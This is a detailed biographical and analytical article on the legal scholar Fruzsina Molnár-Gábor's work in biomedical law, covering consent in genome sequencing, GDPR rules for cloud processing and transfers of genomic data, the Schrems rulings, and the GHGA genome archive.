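# Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor: career and work in biomedical law and data protection

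## Legal training and the doctorate on biotechnology law, to 2015

Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor is a legal scholar who works on the law of medicine, genetics and health data. According to Heidelberg University's *Team* page, she is Professor of International Medical and Health Law and Data Protection Law there and leads a research group at BioQuant, one of the university's life-science research centres. Much of her work starts from the problem that genetic research needs data from patients in many countries, but the rules protecting those patients differ between countries.

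### Education and first posts

Molnár-Gábor studied law at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest and at Heidelberg from 2003 to 2010, according to her profile at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law. She first went to Heidelberg for a semester abroad. In the foreword to *Die internationale Steuerung der Biotechnologie* (2017), which came out of her doctorate, she credits the legal scholar Silja Vöneky with drawing her to questions on the border of ethics and law during that semester. Vöneky also made it possible for her to work at the Max Planck Institute in Heidelberg, first as a student assistant and then as a doctoral candidate.

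The institute employed her as a research fellow from 2010 to 2015. For the first year she belonged to Vöneky's research group on the democratic legitimacy of ethical decisions, where she studied the commercialisation of the human body. Her early publications relate closely to the group's theme of who may set ethical standards for others. Molnár-Gábor's *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2022), her list of publications, includes a Hungarian case note on a European Court of Human Rights judgment about Austria's law on assisted reproduction, and a paper on Brüstle v Greenpeace, a dispute over stem-cell patents. In a 2013 chapter she asked whether Eurotransplant, the organisation that allocates donor organs among several European countries, was setting ethical standards it had no right to set.

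In March 2011 a larger project, EURAT ("Ethical and Legal Aspects of Whole Genome Sequencing"), began at Heidelberg. Whole-genome sequencing means reading a person's complete DNA. Heidelberg University's *Project Description* mentions twelve scholars from the university and its hospital, the German Cancer Research Center, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the Max Planck Institute and a centre for health economics in Hanover. Molnár-Gábor joined as a research assistant to two of them, the international lawyer Rüdiger Wolfrum and Paul Kirchhof, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The project group also included the genome researcher Jan Korbel, with whom she later worked for years. After two years the group published a joint statement with a code for researchers and model texts for informing patients and asking their consent, as Heidelberg University (2013) announced.

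Her official biography lists two further posts. Heidelberg University's *Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor appointed to European Group on Ethics* (2022), a press release, places her on the staff of the Institute for Financial and Tax Law and of the Department of Academic Theology, but gives no dates or duties for either. The foreword to her book largely explains the theology post, which seems unusual for a lawyer. EURAT ran under the Marsilius-Kolleg, the university's centre for work across disciplines. A successor project, on what a genome can predict about a person's future health, followed in 2014 and 2015. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded it, and the Theological Seminary hosted it. Klaus Tanner, who led both projects, came from the theology department, as Heidelberg University's *Public Symposium* announcement shows. So the theology post was very probably her job in the successor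 project rather than in EURAT. No comparable evidence explains the tax-law post.

### One patient, three branches of law

EURAT brought lawyers together with physicians, a theologian and economists. According to the German Research Foundation (DFG) in *Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prizes 2020* (2020), German legal scholars had until then mostly studied biomedical questions within the conventional subjects of criminal, civil and public law. The DFG credits Molnár-Gábor with helping to establish biomedical law as a field in Germany.

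The DFG gives no reason for the division, but it is probably that German law faculties arrange their chairs and examinations by these three branches, and each branch deals with a different part of the same medical act. When a university hospital sequences the genome of a woman with leukaemia, for example, drawing her blood without valid consent may be bodily injury, which is a matter for criminal lawyers. The Civil Code's rules on treatment contracts govern what the doctor has to tell her beforehand and what the hospital owes her if the doctor fails to. Public lawyers deal with what a state hospital may do with her data and how to weigh her rights against the constitutional freedom of research. The Genetic Diagnostics Act, in force since 2010, spans all three branches but excludes research, although sequencing a cancer patient's genome is often both treatment and research.

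The DFG's account is a prize citation and should be read with that in mind. The separation it describes was never complete. Germany already had journals devoted to medical law, and in 2014 Molnár-Gábor published in one that combines medicine, ethics and law, with the EURAT philosopher Gösta Gantner and the cancer researcher Peter Lichter. The DFG's narrower claim, that she writes with and for biomedical researchers and not only in legal journals, is more plausible.

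### What a whole genome does to consent

Molnár-Gábor had already addressed the problem behind her doctorate in an article published three years earlier, *Die Herausforderung der medizinischen Entwicklung für das internationale soft law* (2012). Soft law here means declarations that states adopt without binding themselves legally. She argues that the existing declarations on human genetics rest on an idea of consent that no longer works with whole-genome sequencing.

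Doctors use a conventional genetic test to answer a particular question. When they sequence the whole genome of the woman with leukaemia, they will also find things they were not looking for, such as a raised risk of another disease. In the literature, these were called "incidental findings". Molnár-Gábor prefers "additional findings", because whole-genome sequencing always produces them and so they are not accidental.

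That changes what the patient agrees to. Consent in medicine normally justifies an intrusion into the body. Here the patient consents to the acquisition of information, and neither she nor her doctor can say in advance what that information will be. She may not understand it, and its interpretation will change as research advances. Some of it also concerns her relatives, and her consent cannot justify disclosing knowledge that may change their lives.

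The right not to know is similarly difficult to apply. UNESCO's 1997 declaration lets people decide whether to learn the results of a genetic examination, and the 2003 declaration extends that choice to identifiable relatives. If the woman wants no results at all, her refusal is informed only if she can gauge what she is giving up, and no conversation before the test can tell her that. If she wants only some results, somebody has to describe the unwanted ones at least roughly, and even that may tell her too much. The 2003 declaration also requires fresh consent when the purpose of an investigation changes, but a letter asking whether researchers may now examine her genome for a certain heart condition would let her guess why they are asking.

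This reasoning holds up well because it depends on the breadth of the test and hardly at all on the technology of 2012. It is less clear that genetics is special here. Molnár-Gábor concedes that other medical data share the features by which the 2003 declaration distinguishes genetic data, and she describes the new challenge as mainly one of quantity, though partly of kind. That could be a reason to rethink consent for all data-heavy medicine instead of writing separate rules for genomes.

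### The thesis

Heidelberg's law faculty accepted Molnár-Gábor's dissertation, *Die internationale Steuerung der Biotechnologie* (2015; roughly, "the international governance of biotechnology"), in the winter semester of 2014/15. Vöneky supervised it and Wolfrum wrote the second report. Molnár-Gábor defended it on 5 March 2015 and received her doctorate *summa cum laude*. The dissertation uses the handling of new genetic analyses as its example. English-language pages often translate *Steuerung* as "regulation". Molnár-Gábor explains in a footnote that she avoided that word because it would suggest only binding rules, and most of what she examines is not binding.

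Molnár-Gábor asks how the international community can sensibly govern genetic analyses, and she takes the patient's status as a person as her standard. The first part of her book on sequencing develops this standard from Aristotle, Locke and Kant through the history of human rights to medical ethics, with an excursus on Confucianism, Hinduism, Buddhism and Islam. This breadth serves a purpose, because a standard meant for every member state of UNESCO can hardly rest on European philosophy alone.

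In the second part, Molnár-Gábor identifies four features of sequencing that make it hard to govern. It crosses borders, blurs the line between research and care and the roles of the people involved, and produces additional findings. The intervention also continues after the test, since doctors and researchers can keep drawing new information from a stored sequence. She is most interested in "translational" uses, where results and methods go straight from research into the clinic. Patients can benefit early from such uses, but without the diagnostic certainty of an established procedure. These uses also add a third party to the relationship between doctor and patient, because a scientist who interprets the sequence may not owe the patient a duty of care as her doctor does.

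The third part examines three UNESCO declarations: the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997), the International Declaration on Human Genetic Data (2003) and the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights (2005). Molnár-Gábor follows each from mandate to implementation and asks who took part, how they decided, how much force the text has and whether it deals with the right problems.

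Molnár-Gábor had already criticized UNESCO's declarations bluntly in her 2012 article. In her view, nobody had doubted the best-known principle of the 1997 declaration, that a human being is more than the sum of their genes. The 2003 text amounted to a few general statements, and the 2005 text returned to overarching principles. She attributes this to the procedure. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee writes reports that often describe the difficulties with some precision. A second committee, made up of state representatives, then gets involved, and the final declaration loses much of that precision. Governments resist concrete recommendations even in non-binding texts, because they do not want to rule out uses of a technology that may soon be open to them. Medicine also moves quickly and the member states disagree about values, so the final text is general enough to allow almost any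 interpretation.

In the last chapter of the thesis, Molnár-Gábor proposes that UNESCO improve representation and decision-making, give its declarations more weight even where they lack legal force, choose its topics more precisely, and make promotion and implementation more effective. To give the declarations more weight, she looks to existing international standards and a more suitable role for ethics.

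Molnár-Gábor's account of the problem is more convincing than her proposed solution. If governments water down texts that do not bind them, it's hard to see why they would accept a procedure that gives them less room to do so. She recognised this difficulty in 2012, when she concluded that new standards would need a UNESCO instrument capable of influencing states, but that UNESCO's way of making and implementing decisions was unsuited to producing one. She argued for staying with UNESCO because it is the most important international organisation setting norms for biomedicine, and because national ethics committees need common guidance once research crosses borders. That is a good argument for having an international standard, but it leaves open whether UNESCO can deliver it.

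Duncker & Humblot published the 371-page thesis in 2017, after a partial revision in May 2016. Molnár-Gábor's publication list includes a 2016 promotional award (*Förderpreis*) for it from VG Wort, the German society that collects royalties for authors. In the book, she thanks VG Wort's science fund for a grant towards printing costs. The award and the grant may well be the same, but this is not clear from either source.

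Her list, which runs to June 2022, contains no review of the thesis. The only review it includes, by W. Eberbach in 2017, covers *Genomanalysen als Informationseingriff* (2016), the group volume from EURAT's successor project. In it, Tanner, Kirchhof and colleagues, with Molnár-Gábor among the eight named authors, develop the idea that sequencing is an "informational intervention" that intrudes on the patient's personality rights more than on her body and continues for as long as someone stores the data, so that doctor and patient enter a lasting legal relationship. They also checked the popular promise of a 1,000-dollar genome against German conditions and found that the sequencing materials alone cost well above that.

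### The same genome under the GDPR

Molnár-Gábor observed in 2012 that the blood sample soon loses its importance and that the sequence data need the protection. Once researchers have stored copies in several databases and sent them across borders, it becomes very hard to tell a patient where her data are. From about this point her work turns increasingly to data protection, where the dominant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The EU introduced it in May 2016 to replace an older directive, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. The summary of a talk she gave in Budapest explains that the GDPR gives detail to a fundamental right in Article 8 of the EU Charter (ELTE's *Public Lecture of Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor* (2019)).

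*Personal data* are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as the genome of the woman with leukaemia, filed under her name. Genetic data also belong to a special category that nobody may process without a justification from a closed list.

Before the hospital passes the sequence to researchers, it will usually *pseudonymise* the data by replacing her name with a code and keeping the key somewhere else. For the hospital, which has the key, they remain personal data. For a researcher without the key, they are personal data only if there are means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify her. If no such means exist, the data are *anonymous* and the GDPR does not apply. A whole genome is rarely anonymous, because the sequence is hers alone unless she has an identical twin, and a relative's entry in a genealogy database could lead back to her.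 A count of the patients in a study who carry a given mutation comes much closer to being anonymous.

Anonymity would also limit the medical benefit to patients. As Molnár-Gábor noted in 2012, researchers have to keep reinterpreting a stored sequence if it is to benefit the patient, and they can't report a new finding to a patient they can no longer identify.

The *controller* is the party that decides why and how personal data are used, here the hospital. A cloud company that stores the sequence on the hospital's instructions is a *processor*. A research institute that receives the data and uses them to study its own question also becomes a controller, with a controller's duties towards a patient with whom it has had no contact.

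Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for genetic data it must also be explicit. The patient can withdraw it at any time. It is separate from consent to treatment, so she may give one and refuse the other. Consent to genome research is hard to make specific because, as Molnár-Gábor explained in 2012, nobody knows at the time of signing what later studies will look for. The GDPR's recitals soften this requirement somewhat by allowing people to consent to certain areas of research instead of single projects.

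The so-called *research exemption* is a set of separate allowances, all tied to safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Scientific research counts as compatible with the purpose for which the hospital first collected the data, and researchers may store data for longer than others may. EU or national law can permit them to use genetic data without consent, and can restrict some of the patient's rights, including the rights to see the data and to object. Member states may add their own conditions for genetic data. Two hospitals in different EU countries may therefore need different legal grounds to contribute identically coded genomes to the same study.

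## The Heidelberg Academy and the work with Jan Korbel, 2014 to 2021

Molnár-Gábor joined the WIN-Kolleg of the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities in 2014. The Academy is the learned society of the state of Baden-Württemberg, and the WIN-Kolleg is its programme for interdisciplinary work by early-career researchers. The Academy started the programme in 2002 with money from the state's science ministry, according to its *WIN Research Projects* page. Projects run for three years, and for two more if they pass a review. Fellows normally already have a doctorate, as the Academy's *Jahrbuch 2015* (2016) explains, but the projects in her round began in June or October 2014, before she defended her thesis in March 2015.

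Molnár-Gábor ran the project with Jan Korbel, whom she knew from EURAT, and was its spokesperson. Korbel has led a group at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Heidelberg since 2008 and studies the genetic changes that lead to cancer. The yearbook gives her 2015 address as the university's research unit for constitutional and tax law, which is probably where she held the tax-law post listed in her official biography.

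### One project, several titles

The project changed its name twice, but its two fellows remained the same throughout. Molnár-Gábor's publication list includes a report on "self-regulation in the natural sciences" in the Academy's yearbook for 2014. The reports for 2015 and 2016 are about regulating "new challenges in the natural sciences", with data protection in genetic research as the subtitle. From 2017 the title is "European data protection and data exchange in genetic research". The Academy's *Measuring and Understanding the World Through Science* page uses this last title for the whole project, within a programme that ran from 2014 to May 2019.

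Self-regulation here means rules that researchers write for themselves, such as the EURAT code. The word disappeared from the title, but the Academy's final description still puts particular weight on self-regulation and on how to anchor it in data protection law. The GDPR probably explains the shift. It allows associations to draw up codes of conduct for their field and submit them to a supervisory authority for approval. An approved code can also support data transfers outside the EU if the recipient makes a binding promise to follow it. Molnár-Gábor and Korbel argued for such a code in 2020, in an article whose title describes genomic data sharing in Europe as "stumbling".

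In May 2015, when the project had been running for less than a year, it won the first Manfred Fuchs Prize. The prize is for young researchers in the state who connect different academic cultures and are preparing for a professorship. Manfred Fuchs, a businessman from Mannheim, provided the 10,000 euros of prize money, while the Academy and the state paid for the research. The Academy's *Manfred Fuchs Award* page lists both winners under the title "Self-regulation in the natural sciences – towards the integration of a normative methodology", which is probably the project's original name in full, but the yearbook uses the 2015 project title.

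After the WIN fellowship ended in 2019, Molnár-Gábor stayed in the Academy's college until 2024, according to the Academy's profile. By 2021 she and her staff were reporting on three projects there: the cancer genome data-sharing network EUCANCan, the German Human Genome-Phenome Archive (GHGA), and a project on liability for artificial intelligence. She also co-edited three volumes on constitutional rights and the courts in Hungary and Germany. At least one of them followed an Academy conference in November 2016.

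### Too much data for one institution

The practical problem behind the work with Korbel came from the Pan-Cancer Analysis of Whole Genomes, an international project that Korbel co-led. Cancer geneticists had mostly studied only the genes, which make up about one per cent of the genome. The project compared the whole genomes of each patient's tumour and healthy tissue to find patterns of mutation across many types of cancer. It covered more than 2,800 patients and was expected to produce nearly a petabyte of data, or about 350 gigabytes per patient.

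Researchers usually had to download such data from an archive before analysing them. Downloading datasets of this size could take months, as Korbel explained in EMBL's *The genome in the cloud* (2015). With cloud computing, the data stay in one place and researchers work on them remotely using rented computers. The project analysed data from its first 1,000 or so patients partly on commercial clouds, at a fairly low price.

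Korbel expected commercial providers such as Amazon to become a crucial part of genetic research. But in July 2015, according to the Heidelberger Akademie der Wissenschaften, he and Molnár-Gábor told the EURAT group not to process European patients' data in commercial clouds outside Europe. There is some tension between the two positions, though they are compatible if the company's computers are in Europe. That month, a workshop at EMBL also prepared a white paper proposing a German research cloud for cancer genomes. No German university or research centre had the computers to do the work alone, and the workshop's organisers expected Germany to sequence more than 25,000 genomes by 2018.

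### One patient's genome in the cloud

*Computing patient data in the cloud* (2017), an opinion article in *Genome Medicine*, gives the fullest account of the legal side. Molnár-Gábor wrote it with Korbel, Rupert Lueck and Sergei Yakneen, all from EMBL. It uses the Pan-Cancer project as its example and the GDPR, which did not yet apply, as its standard. To illustrate the argument, suppose that the woman with leukaemia from the earlier example lets her hospital contribute her genome.

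The hospital first pseudonymises a patient's data, but they remain personal data. Pseudonymisation protects the patient less with each piece of information researchers add. A diagnosis together with age and ethnicity may be enough to identify some patients, and genetic studies have also begun to collect lifestyle details, such as how much a patient smokes. Molnár-Gábor and colleagues conclude that researchers who use public clouds may have to store different categories of data separately. This is awkward because combining the categories also makes the data scientifically valuable.

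The hospital and the research institute are controllers, and the cloud company is their processor. The controllers may hire only a company that offers sufficient guarantees. They have to tell the patient what happens to her data, enforce her rights and be able to prove that they have done so. The company has to supply the evidence, allow inspections and delete its copies when the controllers tell it to.

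This division of duties is harder to maintain in practice than on paper, because a research group is a small customer of a global company and, according to Molnár-Gábor and colleagues, can hardly monitor what the company does, if at all. The company may also pass work on to subcontractors without fully disclosing the arrangement. Molnár-Gábor and colleagues suggest that the company might then become a controller in relation to the subcontractor, which seems to go further than the GDPR. A processor that hires another processor needs the controller's authorisation and remains liable to the controller, but it becomes a controller only if it starts deciding for itself what the data are for. Incomplete disclosure is a practical problem in either case, since the hospital can't authorise a subcontractor it doesn't know about.

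Suppose the woman now withdraws her consent and asks the hospital to delete her genome. The GDPR lets researchers keep it if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. One withdrawal rarely does that in a study with thousands of patients, but it might if she had a very rare subtype of leukaemia and the study included only a handful of such patients. Otherwise the hospital has to delete the data and pass her request on. But a public cloud spreads data over many centres and probably holds several copies, and Molnár-Gábor and colleagues regard how to enforce deletion there as an open question. This is a real difficulty, though partly one of contract and design, because a provider that records where it puts each copy can find it again.

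### Sending it to the United States

The hardest step is sending the genome to a *third country*, which in EU data protection law means a country where the GDPR does not apply. The GDPR has no special exception for such transfers when they are for research. The simplest basis for a transfer is an *adequacy decision*, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. The Commission's decision for the United States relied on an arrangement named Safe Harbor. In October 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, the Court of Justice struck down that decision because the Commission had not established that US law limited the authorities' access to Europeans' data or gave Europeans an effective legal remedy.

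Molnár-Gábor and colleagues trace the conflict to two different ideas of privacy. In the US, constitutional protection comes mainly from the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. It does not cover information that people have voluntarily given to others, and under the article's reading this includes data that patients donate to research. US courts had begun to question this rule, and in 2018 the Supreme Court narrowed it for mobile phone location records, but the amendment still did not protect foreigners abroad, such as a patient in Heidelberg. Consenting to research gives the woman with leukaemia control over her data in Europe, but once the data were in the US, her consent would count against her.

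The Commission replaced Safe Harbor with the Privacy Shield in 2016. Molnár-Gábor and colleagues doubted it would last, and she had already asked in the title of a German article whether it was "a shield with holes". Without an adequacy decision, the hospital could use standard contractual clauses, which are terms that the Commission has approved and the recipient signs. The 2015 ruling had cast doubt on these clauses too.

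That leaves the GDPR's exceptions for particular situations, each of which has a problem, according to the article. The patient can explicitly consent to the transfer, but she can have only a very limited understanding of where her data may end up. An exception for her vital interests applies only if she cannot consent, and before the analysis nobody can show that her life depends on it. A last exception, for the controller's compelling interests, covers only occasional transfers affecting few people, so it clearly did not cover the Pan-Cancer project.

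The article also wrongly attributes to the Court of Justice the rule that consent cannot justify repeated, large or routine transfers. The judgment did not deal with consent, and the footnote cites a position paper that the German data protection authorities published three weeks later. The authorities' view mattered a good deal to a German hospital, but a court could have rejected it.

The authors base their case for accommodating research on the EU treaties, which commit the EU to a European Research Area where scientists and knowledge move freely, and on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects scientific freedom. Since the GDPR ranks below both, they argue, courts and authorities should interpret it with the needs of science in mind, including international data sharing. This is a fair argument for reading unclear provisions in favour of research. It doesn't justify much more,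 because the Charter also protects personal data, and the authors accept that scientific freedom mainly protects researchers from interference and doesn't entitle them to support.

### Three kinds of cloud

Molnár-Gábor and colleagues compare three computing arrangements that might help where the law is not flexible enough. Commercial clouds, such as those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, offer almost unlimited computing power on demand, and their security is often good. But customers have little influence on the contract and may not know where the data are. Academic clouds, such as the Embassy Cloud that EMBL runs for its partners, control access tightly and can hold data that must not leave the building. They have less capacity, and only a limited community can use them.

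The authors favour combining the two in a *federated hybrid cloud*. "Hybrid" means that it joins an institution's own computers with rented ones, and "federated" means that several such clouds work together through common technical standards. The woman's genome and clinical record would stay in an academic cloud in Germany. Certified European companies would provide additional computing power for less sensitive data. A partner in Canada could send an analysis program to Heidelberg and get back the results without receiving her genome. Yakneen was developing Butler, software for this kind of work that runs the same analysis on many different clouds.

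This solves several of the earlier problems. The hospital knows where the data are, so it can delete them. Fewer people hold the combinations of data that could identify her, and many transfers become unnecessary. The federation can also grow one site at a time, with different funders and rules at each. The paper cites Helix Nebula, a partnership between European research centres and computing companies, as a precedent.

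The main drawback is the coordination required. Every site has to agree on standards, keep its software compatible and have staff who can run it. The article doesn't estimate the cost or test whether a federated analysis would have been as fast as the commercial one. Three of its four authors also worked for an institution that ran an academic cloud, and at least three of the four had helped write the proposal for a German one. These ties don't make them wrong, but they are relevant when weighing the recommendation.

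A more basic difficulty with the division of labour is that much of the heavy computing in cancer genomics has to be done on sensitive data. Assembling a patient's raw sequence and searching it for mutations takes an enormous amount of computing, and the raw sequence is about the most identifying data a hospital has. Either academic clouds would have to become much larger, or the commercial partners would need access to the genomes after all.

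### What the courts did next

The Court of Justice confirmed the doubts about the Privacy Shield in July 2020, when its *Schrems II* judgment struck down the framework for much the same reasons as Safe Harbor. The Court upheld standard contractual clauses on condition that the sender checks whether the recipient country's law undermines them. If it does, the sender must add safeguards or stop the transfer. This gave the hospital another duty, although the 2017 article had shown how badly it was coping with its existing ones. Within two months, Molnár-Gábor had co-written a guide to the judgment for the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that sets standards for sharing genetic data.

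The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, then issued recommendations that affect the transfer of genomic data. Under them, researchers may send pseudonymised data to a country with far-reaching surveillance if the key stays in Europe and that country's authorities could not identify anyone by combining the data with what they already have. This is feasible for a table of blood values but hard to guarantee for a whole genome. The Board also found no technical safeguard that would work when a cloud company in such a country needs to read the data unencrypted, as most genome analysis requires.

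The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, weakened another part of the 2017 analysis. The article emphasizes where data is stored and suggests that confining a cloud to one jurisdiction could keep a provider from having to disclose data elsewhere. Under the Act, US authorities can order a company subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. A server in Frankfurt therefore protects the woman's genome from such an order only if the company running it is outside US jurisdiction. The article's preference for European companies holds up better than its emphasis on location.

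In July 2023 the Commission adopted a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, after President Biden had signed an executive order limiting surveillance and created a special court for complaints. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025 against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who then appealed. The framework has only partly eased the problem of 2017. US companies can join by certifying that they follow its rules, and the large cloud providers have done so. Most universities and the National Institutes of Health cannot join, because the framework is open only to organisations supervised by certain US trade and transport regulators. A German hospital can therefore rent computers from Amazon more easily than it can share a genome with a cancer researcher at a public university in California.

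In September 2025 the Court of Justice delivered a later ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, in a banking case. An EU banking authority had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people behind them. The authority, which held the key, still had to tell the people concerned who would receive their comments.

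Molnár-Gábor and colleagues had treated coded patient data as personal data without asking whether they were personal for every party that held them, which was the cautious reading at the time. The ruling makes their proposed solution more attractive. If the academic cloud keeps the key and the identifying details, and a company receives only data it cannot trace to anyone, the company may fall outside the GDPR for those data. The hospital gains less, because it must still name the company to the patient, and the Court did not decide whether the transfer rules apply when data are personal for the sender but not for the recipient abroad. For the genome itself, the ruling may change little, because a recipient with access to genealogy databases might well have the means to identify the patient.

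The Pan-Cancer project finished before most of this happened, publishing its main results in February 2020 with Molnár-Gábor among the many authors. By then it had involved over 1,300 scientists and clinicians from 37 countries and analysed more than 2,600 genomes, according to EMBL's *Protecting data in the cloud*. Korbel said there that the project's leaders had consulted ethicists and lawyers to stay within international and national rules. The code of conduct that many researchers wanted was still unfinished.

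### The awards of 2019 and 2020

In 2019 Molnár-Gábor received the Young Scholar Award of ReNEUAL, a network of researchers on EU administrative law. Molnár-Gábor does not give the network's reasons but lists the award with a case study on how authorities decide individual cases, so the award seems to have had little to do with genomes.

Molnár-Gábor won the Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prize in 2020, when she was 35 and still at the Heidelberg Academy. The DFG and the federal research ministry award it each year to researchers who do not yet have a permanent professorship, and the DFG regards it as the most important German prize for early-career researchers. A committee chose ten winners from 126 nominees in all fields, and each winner received 20,000 euros, according to the DFG's *Ten Researchers to Receive Germany's Most Important Award for Early Career Researchers* (2020). The ceremony was planned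 for May in Berlin but took place online in November.

The DFG praised her for helping to establish biomedical law in Germany and for "genuine interdisciplinary dialogue" with experts in biomedicine. It also mentioned that she belonged to working groups on machine learning in medical technology and on the future of medicine. The DFG did not single out any publication, but the 2017 cloud article fits its description well, because Molnár-Gábor, a lawyer, wrote it with three colleagues from a molecular biology laboratory for a journal that geneticists read.

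## The Heidelberg professorship and health data law, from 2021

Molnár-Gábor accepted a professorship at Heidelberg University at the end of 2021, a year after receiving the Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prize. Her chair belongs to the Faculty of Law, but she and her group work at BioQuant, on the science campus.

In November 2026 the group had fourteen members besides her, according to Heidelberg University. Eight had studied or were studying law, and one of them was also finishing a degree in computer science. Most of the others came from political science, economics, philosophy or mathematics. One member, Simon Parker, wrote his doctorate on how friends influence teenagers' offending, and coordinated data protection at the genome archive GHGA before joining full-time.

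The group analyses the law on new medical technologies and develops standards for it, according to Heidelberg University's *Governance of Emerging Technologies in Medical Research and Health Care*. The projects listed there have outside funding, but the list is undated and some may have ended. The Volkswagen Foundation funds work on AI for prostate cancer treatment in a region with 8 per cent of Germany's population. The federal research ministry funds a project on a shared cloud for business and science, as well as TrustDNA, a project on "data trusts" that would make patients' data available to companies and public institutions under fixed rules. The Carl Zeiss Foundation funds work on medical imaging, and the DFG funds GHGA.

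In early 2026 the chair was also looking for a lawyer to assess the regulation of research in SynthImmune, a Heidelberg cluster of excellence on synthetic immunology. The post was part-time and initially for one year, according to a Heidelberg University job notice.

### A national archive that cannot sign a contract

GHGA stores human genomes and related molecular data so that other researchers can find and request them. GHGA's page *Prof. Dr. Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor* lists her as a co-spokesperson and a member of its steering committee. At least seven investigators are co-spokespersons, according to GHGA's own list. She is not on the four-member board that leads the archive, but she helps lead its workstream on ethical and legal questions.

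One of the workstream's main products is a legal framework for the archive. *The Legal and Data Protection Concept* (Parker, Deschler and colleagues, 2023) explains the problem the framework had to solve. GHGA consists of nineteen institutions, seven of which store data, but it is not a legal entity and can't sign agreements. Without the framework, a hospital might have had to negotiate with several institutions before submitting even one genome.

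Under the solution they adopted, the hospital needs only one contract, with the German Cancer Research Center, which becomes its processor and engages the seven storage sites as sub-processors. If the hospital wants to deposit the genome of the woman with leukaemia, it signs the contract, and GHGA chooses a storage site. The hospital first submits a non-identifying description of the dataset, then uploads the encrypted genome and clinical details.

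A researcher who finds the description in the public catalogue sends a request to the hospital, where a committee usually reviews it. If the hospital agrees, the two sides sign a transfer agreement and the hospital tells GHGA to release the data. GHGA encrypts a copy with a key the researcher supplies, and the researcher can download the copy for a limited period.

The hospital remains the controller throughout, and GHGA has no say in who gets access. This makes responsibility clear, but GHGA cannot overrule a refusal or speed up a slow committee. The researcher also receives a copy of the genome, which the approach in the 2017 cloud article was meant to avoid. Parker and colleagues planned to add a secure environment where researchers could analyse data without downloading them.

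The workstream also helps hospitals ask for consent. GHGA announced four modules, written by Molnár-Gábor and nine colleagues, that hospitals can insert into their consent forms. They cover data sharing, de-identification, controlled access and the patient's options. *Developing Consent Tools for the Research Community at the German Human Genome-Phenome Archive* (2023) describes a "legacy consent toolkit" that helps researchers check whether the original consent for older collections covers new research.

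The scope of an old consent form is disputed. In 2026 the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines that take a fairly narrow view of broad consent. *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the field of research must be clearly defined and researchers must not leave a purpose vague if they could have foreseen it. The guidelines are not binding, but the national authorities that supervise hospitals sit on the Board. A patient who agreed to "medical research" in 2012 may therefore not have agreed to every use intended for the archive, and no toolkit can fix that unless she is asked again.

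GHGA's future became somewhat more secure in July 2026, when the federal and state governments extended the NFDI, the national programme it belongs to, until 2038, according to Eufinger (2026) in *GHGA welcomes the long-term continuation of the NFDI*. A year earlier, they had renewed GHGA's funding but cut it by about 30 per cent.

### Work for international bodies

Molnár-Gábor also co-edits the monthly GDPR briefs of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH). Each brief explains a legal question to people who work with genomic data. One from March 2020, by the lawyer Ruth Boardman, covers what a research organisation must check before it hires a cloud company. GA4GH notes that the briefs give the consensus of the forum that publishes them and are not legal advice. They are useful to a laboratory without a lawyer, but a supervisory authority may disagree with them.

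She is also a member of the working group on ethical, legal and social issues in the 1+ Million Genomes Initiative, through which European countries agreed in 2018 to make at least a million genomes accessible across borders. Her profile at the Centre of Genomics and Policy in Montreal lists both roles without dates. It also mentions a 2022 EU appointment, so it was probably accurate in or after that year. The guide to *Schrems II* shows that she was already writing for the Global Alliance in 2020.

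### Four countries under one regulation

In *Harmonization after the GDPR?* (2021), Molnár-Gábor and five co-authors compared how Germany, Greece, Latvia and Sweden used the freedom the GDPR leaves them to set rules on sharing health and genetic data. They also assessed the EU's plans for a European Health Data Space in light of these differences.

The four countries' laws vary a good deal. German federal law allows research on sensitive data without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. Sweden requires ethical approval for research on such data even if the patient has consented. In Latvia, a public authority can permit research on medical records when researchers cannot reasonably obtain consent. Greece bans the use of genetic data for health and life insurance.

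According to Gasparoni's *Publication on harmonization after the GDPR* (2022), the comparison found that the harm such differences do to harmonisation depends largely on the legal character of the EU provision behind them. The proposal is to choose EU measures on that basis. For example, if authorities in two countries disagree about what "scientific research" means in the GDPR, common guidance or a code of conduct may be enough. But if the GDPR expressly lets a country add conditions for genetic data, the EU would have to legislate, because a code cannot override the national statute.

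This also limits what Molnár-Gábor and Korbel's code of conduct, proposed a year earlier, could achieve. They had acknowledged in *Genomic data sharing in Europe is stumbling* (2020) that member states may go beyond the GDPR's level of protection and restrict the use of genomic data.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) attributes the fragmentation mainly to biobanks, ethics committees and data protection officers, who misread the law and each added their own forms and approvals. It also acknowledges that the GDPR left so much room for national rules that fragmentation was more than probable. Better training would help prevent misreadings but do little about differences between national rules.

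Another objection is that researchers could avoid many national differences by relying on consent. *Broad consent under the GDPR* (2020) argues that explicit consent is always available as a legal ground, whereas the research exemptions depend on national legislation that some countries lack. The more researchers use the exemptions, the more they will have to follow different national rules. The exemptions do create this problem, but countries also differ over consent. According to *Federated, governed, and interoperable* (2026), some accept one broad consent for many future studies, while others require an ethics committee to approve each new use.

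### A human right to science

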